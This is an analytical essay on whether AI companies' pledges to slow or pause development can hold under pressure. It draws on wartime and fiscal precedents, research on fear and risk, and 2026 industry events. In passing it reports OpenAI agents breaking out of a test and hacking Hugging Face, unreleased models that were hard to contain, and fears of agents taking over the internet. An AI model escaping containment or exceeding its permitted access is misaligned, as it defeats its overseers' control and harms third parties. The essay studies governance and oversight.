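The United States entered the First World War largely because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 banned the practice. Submarines had to follow the same rules as surface ships, so they could not normally sink a merchant vessel until its crew and passengers were safe. A further agreement in 1936 repeated the rule, and Japan was a party to both.

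The United States kept its promise for about four and a half hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan (Morgan 2016, in a review of *Execute Against Japan*).

The decision was older than the attack, although it looks like the act of a country in a hot state, shocked and furious, abandoning its principles the same afternoon. Wisecup (2010), in another review of the book, describes a memorandum of March 1941 that recommended unrestricted warfare. The General Board, which advised the Navy's leadership, rejected it, but Stark kept it. He knew that the State Department would never agree, so he did not ask before the war. He told the admiral commanding the Asiatic Fleet of his intentions by letter and personal messenger. There is apparently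 no record of any civilian leader taking part in the decision. The historian Samuel Flagg Bemis, whom Morgan quotes, called the motives "coolly, studiously strategic". Japan depended on imports, and submarines were the only American ships that could reach its trade routes immediately.

The hot state mattered later, when submariners had to carry out the order. Holwitt (2009), in *Execute Against Japan*, the history that both reviews discuss, reports that submariners at Pearl Harbor had no moral qualms, and that one of them asked who could have any after a sneak attack. The attack did not breach the submarine rules, so it did not release the United States from them, but it made people much less inclined to object.

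The treaty had some effect in peacetime. Submarine captains had trained to fight warships, and many expected to be treated as pirates if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning. As a result, the Navy had developed few of the tactics it later used. Almost nobody below the top had known what was coming, so the force also had no rules limiting its attacks. When one captain asked whether he had to keep sinking fishing boats, his admiral told him to let his conscience be his guide.

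American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, and nobody punished the United States. The Navy never formally dropped the promise, and Holwitt found that the instructions it reissued in April 1944 still required submarines to obey Article 22. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines. According to the text PHDN reproduces, the judges declined to base his sentence on breaches of submarine law, partly because the Americans had fought the same way from their first day in the war.

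The threat of Japan retaliating in kind could have done little to protect this promise, because Japan had much more to lose from a war on merchant shipping than the United States did.

In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared these three kinds of warfare and attributed most of the difference to the culture of the armed forces, meaning their settled beliefs about how to win. The Royal Air Force existed as a separate service largely because of its faith in bombing, so it kept pressing for permission. No major service had built itself around gas. The American submarine force fits this explanation less well, since it had trained for a different kind of war and changed almost overnight. Still, if Legro is broadly right, his finding is a bad sign for pause pledges. A company set up to build the most capable AI is in a similar position to Bomber Command,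 because its staff, money and status all depend on the activity it has promised to stop.

### Deficit targets with an automatic penalty

Only enemies had the power to penalise the governments that broke these wartime promises. In December 1985 the United States Congress tried to attach a penalty to its own promise to eliminate the federal deficit, which had grown very large. The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act required the deficit to fall to zero by 1991. If forecasts showed a deficit too far above the year's target, automatic cuts would apply across a wide range of programmes, with half of the cuts coming from defence. The idea was that both parties would dislike the cuts enough to agree on something better.

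It included escape clauses for war and recession. Congress needed neither of them, because it changed the targets instead. These are the figures in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

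The first round of cuts, in 1986, was small. The Supreme Court then struck down the mechanism because it gave an officer answerable to Congress the power to order cuts. Congress fixed the mechanism in September 1987, but used the same law to raise the deficit targets and postpone the balanced budget by two years.

The penalty depended on a forecast made near the start of each year. A deficit that grew afterwards did not trigger the penalty, so Congress and the White House had an incentive to make optimistic assumptions about the economy. They also used accounting tricks, such as moving a military payday from one fiscal year into the next.

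By the autumn of 1990, a weakening economy and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks had pushed the deficit forecast so far above the target that the law required cuts of roughly a third in many programmes. Hardly anyone believed Congress would allow this, and that November Congress replaced the system.

The law may have done some good. The deficit fell sharply in 1987, although a tax reform brought in unusually high revenue that year, and the threat of cuts gave budget negotiators a reason to settle. But the penalty grew with the size of the failure, so the threat was least believable when the failure was large. The legislature that had made the promise could also cancel the penalty by an ordinary vote.

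The more modest replacement worked better. It limited the spending that Congress approved each year and required new tax cuts or benefits to be paid for, but it no longer promised a particular deficit, which depended partly on the economy. Those limits largely held until a surplus appeared in 1998. Congress then got around them by labelling ordinary spending as an emergency, including money for the 2000 census, which the constitution requires every ten years. An AI company that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe low has a similar problem to Congress in 1985, because it cannot fully control or measure the result. A promise about how much computing power it will use would be easier to keep and harder to manipulate.

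### Gold in wartime

Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. Major wars made this promise very hard to keep, because governments wanted to print money to pay for them. Britain stopped exchanging notes for gold in 1797, during its war with revolutionary France, and did not fully resume until 1821. The United States suspended the promise during its Civil War and resumed in 1879. Both returned to the pre-war rate, even though this meant years of falling prices, which hurt farmers and other debtors.

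Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland, the latter of whom had helped to show why governments gain from tying themselves to rules, argue in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995) that these suspensions were part of the promise. In their view, everyone understood that a government would pay in gold except during a major war, and would return to the old rate afterwards. A government that kept to this rule could borrow cheaply in the next war, because lenders expected to be repaid at full value.

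The clause worked partly because anyone could see whether there was a war, and no government would start one just to leave the gold standard. It was just as easy to check whether a government had returned to the old rate. A promise with these features can survive a 24-year interruption.

However, the understanding is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Britain meant the 1797 suspension to last for weeks. In 1811 Parliament rejected a committee's advice to set a date for resuming, and some people wanted to return at a lower rate. In the United States a political party campaigned against resumption in the 1870s. Creditors won the political fight in both countries, but they could have lost it.

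After 1914 the pattern broke down. Britain returned to its old rate in 1925, suffered high unemployment as a result, and left the gold standard in 1931, in peacetime. France returned at about a fifth of its pre-war rate. Germany's hyperinflation had already destroyed savings held in its currency. In 1933 and 1934 the United States, also at peace, cut the dollar's value in gold by about 41%. It also cancelled clauses in private and public contracts that promised payment in gold, and in 1935 the Supreme Court let most of this stand.

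Bordo and Kydland's reading therefore fits a few leading countries before 1914 much better than it fits the gold standard in general. Barry Eichengreen, in *Golden Fetters* (1992), explains the change partly by who held power. Before the war, few of the people who lost their jobs when a government defended its currency could vote. By the 1920s many could, and they had trade unions and parties to represent them. Keeping the promise now depended on people who had never made it and who were hurt most when it was kept.

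The comparison with AI has a further limit. A government could suspend the gold standard in wartime and keep most of its benefit, which came from the long periods of peace on either side, whereas a pause pledge is a rule for emergencies.

### Fourteen days

The limit on embryo research is the most peaceful of these cases. An American ethics board suggested in 1979 that scientists should not keep human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same. At about 14 days, an embryo develops the first visible sign of a body plan and can no longer split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and breaking it can be punished with prison. About a dozen countries have similar laws, while elsewhere, including most of the United States, scientists have followed the limit as a guideline.

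For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory restrained almost nobody, because the embryos died after about a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept them alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the limit. No federal law required the New York team to stop, so the guideline held when it first restricted what researchers could do.

Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research took experiments past the limit off its list of forbidden practices. Its 2021 guidelines called for public discussion and suggested that specialist committees could consider longer experiments where there was broad support and the law allowed it. The society had reasonable scientific grounds, since research into the third and fourth weeks might help to explain miscarriages and birth defects. But scientists had known much of this for years without pressing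 for a change, and they began to press hard once they could nearly do the experiments.

The guidelines did not change any country's law. In November 2024 Britain's regulator recommended extending the 14-day limit to 28 days, but the limit stayed in force because it is set by an act of Parliament, which the regulator cannot change. This shows that a law can outlast its support among the people it restricts, because they have to persuade somebody else in public before they can go past the limit. It doesn't prove that legal limits resist strong pressure, since few people stand to make a lot of money from the extra two weeks.

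### What the six cases have in common

The table counts how long each promise lasted after there was something to gain by breaking it.

| Promise | Pressure | What backed it | How long it lasted under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to bomb civilians (Britain) | Defeat in France | Fear of retaliation, neutral opinion | Five days, then a gradual slide |
| Not to use gas (Europe) | Threat of invasion, then a long war | Fear of retaliation | Almost six years |
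| Not to sink merchant ships without warning (United States) | War with a country that lived on imports | A treaty with no enforcer | About four and a half hours |
| To cut the deficit | Unpopular cuts and tax rises | Automatic cuts that Congress could cancel | 21 months, then looser targets |
| To pay in gold | Major wars | Lenders' future trust | Suspended early, resumed before 1914, often abandoned later |
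| To stop at 14 days | New laboratory methods | Law in some countries, guidelines in others | Five years as a guideline; not ended by the 2021 guidelines where it was law |

Promises that relied on reciprocity include the best single success and one of the worst failures. Reciprocity protected a promise when a breach would have been obvious, the other side could hit back hard, and cheating offered little advantage. The gas promise met all three conditions. The bombing promise met only the second, and in Poland it met none. Rival AI companies that agreed to slow down would be closer to the bombing case, because the line between permitted and forbidden work is blurred and the gain from crossing it could be enormous. Companies would also sometimes react to false reports about each other, as happened with Rotterdam.

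Only one of the six promises, the legal version of the 14-day limit, has outside enforcement, and it has lasted longer than the guideline. The deficit law seemed to have outside enforcement too, but the promiser controlled the penalty. Bondholders had some power over governments that wanted to borrow, but less when those governments had more urgent problems than the cost of their next loan. One success under light pressure is weak evidence, though the law and the guideline make an unusually good comparison because the same scientific advance put pressure on both in the same years.

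The age of a promise is little evidence of whether it will hold in a crisis. Britain's restraint in the air looked solid for eight months, and the 14-day guideline for more than 30 years, but for most of that time there was little to gain by breaking either. The United States dropped the 11-year-old submarine rule on the first day that it mattered. A record of keeping a promise despite hardship is better evidence. Britain's return to gold in 1821 gave lenders good reason to expect another return after the next great war, and Britain did return in 1925. Even with that record, it left gold again in 1931, when unemployment was far higher and a different electorate chose the government.

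The size of the temptation could explain much of this, even without reciprocity or enforcement. Gas was not very useful, and no country needed research on 15-day-old embryos to win a war. Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. But the temptation in an AI crunch would probably be closer to the one Britain faced in May 1940, so a company's record of keeping easy promises should not reassure anyone very much. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge after almost two and a half years, during which the pledge had never required a pause.

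## Whether alarm makes leaders more reckless or more careful

A frightened AI company might want more safety than it had planned for. Loewenstein's theory of hot and cold states predicts that calm people will misjudge what they later want. It doesn't require that people be more cautious when calm, though those who doubt that calm-time promises will survive a crunch usually assume this. The experiments on broken resolutions mostly involved hunger, craving or the excitement of an auction, whereas the people running AI companies in the autumn of 2026 said they were worried.

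### What fear and anger do to risk-taking

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that frightened people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices. Although anger is unpleasant, as fear is, angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of frightened people. Their explanation is that anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, fear comes with a sense of lacking both, and people carry these feelings into other decisions.

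In their first study, 75 students answered questionnaires about how fearful and angry they generally were. They then chose between two responses to an epidemic, one certain to save some of the people at risk and the other a gamble on saving everybody or nobody. In the second, 601 students estimated their chances of various future events, such as having a heart attack before 50. A later study made people frightened or angry and found the same pattern. However, a few differences fell just short of statistical significance.

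Lu, Efendić and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the studies of people's general temperament with 780 Americans online. Angrier people again leaned further towards the gamble, by 0.42 points on a six-point scale for each extra point on a four-point anger scale, after allowing for fear and happiness. This effect is small, since anger alone explained only about 1% of the differences in people's preferences. More fearful people were gloomier about their own futures, but there was no clear sign that they gambled less.

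Angrier people expected more good events, such as a doubled income, but also more bad ones, such as a car accident. An angry executive might therefore overestimate the chance of winning a race without ignoring the chance of a disaster.

Pooling more studies gives stronger evidence that fear goes with caution. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people and found an average correlation of 0.22 between the two. Roughly, if half of a large group were frightened and half of the whole group took a gamble, that correlation would mean about 39% of the frightened people took it, compared with 61% of the others. The average correlation was higher in studies with real rewards (0.30) than in those without (0.16).

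Two other averages from Wake and colleagues are harder to fit with Lerner and Keltner's account. Experiments that compared frightened people with people in a neutral mood gave an average of 0.25, but comparisons with angry people gave only 0.13. If anger made people bolder than they are when calm, the comparison with angry people should have produced the bigger difference. In the five results from choices framed as losses, fear had almost no effect on average. This could matter for AI, because a company may see a pause mainly as the loss of its lead. But these are small groups of studies that differ in other ways.

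Other experiments are similarly mixed. In *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, people who had seen pictures of frightened faces gambled less than usual and people who had seen angry faces gambled more, but these changes appeared when the choice was framed as a gain. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022) reviewed 28 experiments and found effects that only partly matched the theory. There is decent evidence that frightened people tend to be somewhat more careful than calm ones, and less consistent evidence that angry people are more reckless.

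Whether fear makes people more cautious may also depend on the source of the risk. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, used a writing task to make people frightened or angry, then let them play for substantial amounts of real money. When chance decided the outcome, the frightened people were more cautious than the angry ones. When the outcome depended on what another person did, the frightened people were much more willing than the angry ones to take the risk. When a lottery with the same payoffs replaced the other person, the frightened people were again the more cautious group.

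Releasing a model that might misbehave is a bit like playing a lottery, while pausing first in the hope that a rival will follow is a bet on other people. If the result carries over to companies, frightened leaders would be more willing than angry ones to hold back the risky model and to pause first. But racing ahead in the hope that a rival will back down is also a bet on other people, so fear would not always make leaders more careful.

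An AI crunch could produce fear or anger. A company that loses control of its own AI has reason to be afraid and nobody else to blame. A company that discovers a competitor has stolen its model is more likely to be angry, as American submariners were after Pearl Harbor. The alarm of 2026 was mainly about AI itself, so it is weak evidence of how leaders would react to a provocation by a rival company or a foreign government.

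### What the planners could not have known

People in a crisis may also know things that the people who planned for it did not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He says that studying those models to learn about alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

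If Amodei is right, a rule written in 2023 could easily have required a pause too early, and he is a better judge now, when he is more anxious, than he was then. But this argument is convenient for the head of a company that spent those years building AI. Someone could also put off a pause every year by saying that next year's models will be more useful to study. A pause in 2023 might also have given governments time to write laws, and Amodei lists time for public debate as a benefit of slowing down now.

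It is hard to tell whether fear or new information has made a leader more careful, because a frightening event usually supplies both. Their effects may differ in how long they last. A leader who was only frightened will probably lose interest in restraint once the incident is out of the news, while one who learned something from it should still want restraint when nothing alarming is happening.

### From the June statement to the September essay

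On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. Quartz reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who helped write the piece, compared his situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake in comments to CNN.

Anthropic was not yet asking anyone to slow down, and it still opposed pausing alone. Fortune (2026) reports that it would support a pause only if several leading labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions and each could verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought verification would be difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It also warned that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure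 (quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2026). This warning fairly describes an AI crunch. Anthropic had dropped its own pause pledge about three months before it gave the warning.

In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a letter asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that chief executives and chief scientists were among the 1,134 people who signed on the first day. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees wanted to prepare for a future slowdown and did not call for an immediate one. The day after the letter was published, Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios.

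The tone changed in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, echoed the warning. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks public opinion was already shifting because of the Hugging Face attack, the growing number of scientists expressing concern, and a report of people trying to use Claude for research that could help them build biological weapons.

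On 12 September Amodei published his essay, which called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it, but not to stop training models altogether.

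*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had conspicuously stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public that year, saying it had too much safety work to do.

On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists his opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with competition and the profit motive. He softened his position a little in early November, telling reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But two weeks later he told foreign leaders that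 he opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, when things were fairly calm, and its chief executive urged restraint in September, when people were alarmed. We would expect the opposite if pressure simply made leaders reckless, so this order fits the research on fear much better than it fits that view.

The reversal is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic refused in February to promise that it would stop alone, and Amodei did not promise this in September either. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a company loses 6 by pausing. It gains 5 from lower risk if its rivals also pause, but only 1 if they carry on. If fear then makes the danger seem a quarter worse, those gains rise to 6.25 and 1.25, so the company now wants a joint pause but still not a lone one. A frightened company could therefore sincerely want everybody to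 slow down and still refuse to go first.

### What the companies did next

The companies continued to release more capable models in the two months after the essay. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranks models on its own index, while the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These were among the main results from October and November:

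| Date in 2026 | Company | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon | First on the Artificial Analysis index, while open only to selected users |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Record score of 174 on the Epoch index |
| By 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index |
| 18 November | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | Third on the Artificial Analysis index |

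Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra's record of 169 on the Epoch index by five points. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. Epoch found that Fable 5.2 was ahead of the earlier trend.

Anyone who hoped that the September statements would quickly slow the arrival of stronger models would have been disappointed. This doesn't prove that the company leaders were insincere. They had probably done much of the work on these models before September, and Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast. Scores for public models are also weak evidence of how fast a company is moving internally.

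There were also some signs of restraint. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in July and restricted work on Astra in August. Both steps came before the essay but after the Hugging Face attack, so they fit the idea that alarm makes companies more careful. After the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 30 November Anthropic announced its six-week delay to improve security.

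Government action forced some of the year's other delays. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that export controls had led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and that US officials had then forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities. These delays show that a government can make a company wait, but they are not examples of companies restraining themselves.

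On 24 November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

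The report supports the view that people closest to the danger can become more careful, since these employees stood to gain financially from the models' release. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though Anthropic acknowledged that this would not make the models safe.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and criticised it for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the pause pledge. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

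### Whether the alarm was self-interested

Many sceptics thought the companies had commercial reasons to sound alarmed. A warning that a company's product might soon build its own successors also advertises how powerful the product is. Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering in the same week as its June statement, days after investors valued it at $965 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) draws attention to the timing.

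Others suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Berkowitz suggests, less cynically, that the companies may have seen self-restraint as the only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and members of Congress were demanding action.

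In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, noting that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly by making competitors do testing that it already does. He adds that the company could revise the proposals if they got in its way.

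Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported regulation even though people accuse it of hype and regulatory capture for doing so. In the company's defence, its fiercest rivals endorsed the essay, which would be odd if the plan helped only Anthropic. Martin notes that AI stocks fell the following week, so the talk of a slowdown also seems to have hurt the industry financially. More than 1,200 employees signed the July letter, and many of them presumably own shares in their companies.

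These replies are only partly convincing. All the leading companies could benefit from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet, and an endorsement on social media doesn't commit anyone to anything. Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's public offering is better evidence because it could have been expensive. But Karpf thinks Anthropic was beating OpenAI commercially, and if so, OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait.

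Sacks's challenge is also less decisive than it sounds, because a sincerely frightened leader and one who only wants to look responsible would act in much the same way. A frightened leader who expected rivals to carry on would call for rules that bind everyone and keep releasing models in the meantime. Altman did weaken the excuse that rivals will carry on when he said that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, since he evidently thought a company could do some things alone.

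### What would settle the matter

The best evidence that alarm makes a company more careful would be a costly delay that it would not have made without the alarm. Companies often delay models because the chips are late or the training has gone badly, and they could easily call these delays caution. So the company would need to put its schedule on record beforehand, perhaps with an outside evaluator if the dates were too sensitive to publish. It would then have to miss a date for a stated safety reason and say what had to change before work resumed.

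The delay should also apply to training, and the evaluator should check that the company didn't move the computing power to another model. The delay would be most convincing if a close rival kept releasing models and the delaying company lost customers or value as a result. A three-month delay that lowered a company's share price just before a public offering would be much harder to explain as self-interest than Anthropic's six-week delay, which investors welcomed.

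Even a delay like that would not show whether fear or knowledge caused it. To find out, researchers could track what the companies do during several months without a new incident. They could also record leaders' private estimates of the danger before and after an event like the Hugging Face attack, and compare them with how much their companies were willing to give up each time. If the estimates stayed high while the willingness to give anything up declined, fear was probably the main cause.

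## What could hold rival AI companies to a promise to slow down

A leader who wants everyone to slow down but refuses to go first needs assurance that rivals will stop too. That assurance might come from a promise conditional on rivals' actions, a contract, outsiders working inside each company, a law, or the companies' own staff. These differ most in who decides when to stop and how easily a company could back out.

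### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can sincerely promise to stop if its rivals do, even when it would be foolish to promise to stop alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of promises about competitors. It contains the two promises to delay that were left after the February rewrite, and one about safeguards that a rival has developed:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What limits the promise |
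|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | It ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs | Anthropic assesses the competitors' precautions itself |
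| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for the same cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic need not delay a model |

Anthropic would probably copy a safeguard even in a crunch if doing so required little sacrifice. The promise to match careful competitors is more demanding, but it can't start a slowdown. If two companies both make this promise and are already careful, each has to stay at least as careful as the other. But if neither is careful, neither has a careful competitor to match, so the promise doesn't require them to change anything.

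These promises may already apply. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently said it meets its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. Even if this is the appendix's threshold for a highly capable model, Anthropic seems to have no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and nobody has shown that all its close competitors have contained the risk.

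Anthropic decides for itself which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell. It can also change its promises quickly. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect, so a rival that had slowed down because of the old one might get no warning. Six months' notice of any weakening would make the promises much more useful to a rival, and would barely constrain Anthropic if it intended to keep them.

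A company could also name the rivals it is waiting for and the evidence it would accept. So that no company has to go first, each could give a signed pledge to a trustee, who would put all the pledges into effect on the same day once enough companies had signed.

Joining such an arrangement might reduce what companies spend on safety. Anthropic recommends that developers of highly capable models protect them against the strongest plausible thieves, but would not count companies bound by a credible safety regime as threats to one another. The saving would be small if the most capable thieves worked for a government outside the regime.

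### Pausing together

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 GovAI paper by Alaga and Schuett, gives the most detailed plan for a joint pause. Under this plan, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models it has already released, and stops publishing related research. Other developers hear about the failure and do the same. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes once the models pass a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one the model failed.

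Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan:

| Version | Who runs the tests | What makes developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | Contractual penalties, with developers watching each other | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | Monitoring by the auditor, under its contract with each developer | The auditor |
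| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator, with fines | The regulator |

If companies had agreed to a joint pause, one that admitted its model was dangerous would stop its rivals as well as itself. That would ease the pressure Karnofsky felt to conclude that a model was safe. But a company that was falling behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up. Alaga and Schuett mention this as a risk if each company has its own auditor.

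Alaga and Schuett favour the mutual auditor as a compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. It takes the decision away from people who are under pressure or who would gain by continuing, and the auditor can end a pause that turns out to be a mistake. However, rivals would have to stop work on "similar" models, and Alaga and Schuett don't define "similar". A company with a valuable model would have a strong reason to argue that its model was different. Also, no one can restrict access to a model once its developer has let people download it.

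A contract also leaves the company free to pay the penalty and carry on. If everyone stops, a much smaller penalty is enough to deter this, as in the earlier worked example, but a company close to a decisive lead might still pay.

In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that AI labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This was easy to agree with in 2023, when no lab was about to lose billions by pausing.

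### The antitrust problem

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against the kind of joint pause the company said in June it would support.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal without considering any justification, such as agreements to limit output. Competitors who agree to stop developing and releasing products are, on the face of it, limiting output.

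The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead sees little risk when each company decides for itself, because there is no agreement to challenge. A contract between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The features that make a pause likely to hold, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties, are also the best evidence that the companies made an agreement.

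Even if a court weighed harms and benefits, it might not count safety as a benefit. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI companies could reply that their product threatens people who never bought it, and a court might be more sympathetic to that. But the litigation could take years, and the companies would meanwhile face claims for triple damages.

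Agreements between rival companies not to train better models are legally suspect for good reason. The companies could save billions of dollars while still selling their existing models, and their customers would lose the benefit of competition. Felstead therefore wants a narrow exception for safety, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the antitrust risk of a joint pause by explaining when they would weigh its benefits. They have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several commenters have asked them to protect work on safety. But guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and a later administration could withdraw it. A law requiring companies to stop at a certain threshold would remove most of the risk, because companies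 would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with each other.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a contract between rivals to slow down, but it does not explain why a company won't slow down alone. It also does not prevent a company from delaying its own models, letting outside evaluators in or asking Congress to bind every company. Anthropic did all three in the autumn of 2026.

### Evaluators with access like an employee's

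In September Amodei called for each company to have embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as its employees. They could see a worrying test result before managers had decided how to present it. They could also tell whether a company's stated reason for changing its policy matched the one its staff had been discussing, which would help separate an honest correction from an excuse.

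Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's study of its research, so a rival that relies on the conclusions has to trust METR.

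Reporting can matter a good deal, because restraint may depend on rivals quickly discovering that a company has cheated, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the evaluator would need permission to tell the rivals, or at least a regulator, since the company's own managers would mostly know already.

The rules for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give reviewers some power, but not the final decision. A reviewer sees a nearly complete report and may publicly criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct without revealing confidential information. The reviewing organisation and its reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company has to arrange a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer still decide whether to go ahead. If their case for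 going ahead depends heavily on the danger from other companies' models, the board and the trust must also approve.

An evaluator could have stronger powers. A company could agree not to start a large training run until the evaluator approved it, or the evaluator could have a duty to warn every other participating company when a model failed a test. If one organisation worked inside several companies and had this duty to warn, embedded evaluation would closely resemble Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor.

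A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also send them away, or gradually stop inviting them to important meetings. This would be harder if the company had promised to announce any reduction in access, because the announcement would itself be a warning. Evaluators who spend months inside a company might also come to share its sense of urgency, and then they would no longer be useful as a check on it.

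### Two accords without a duty to stop

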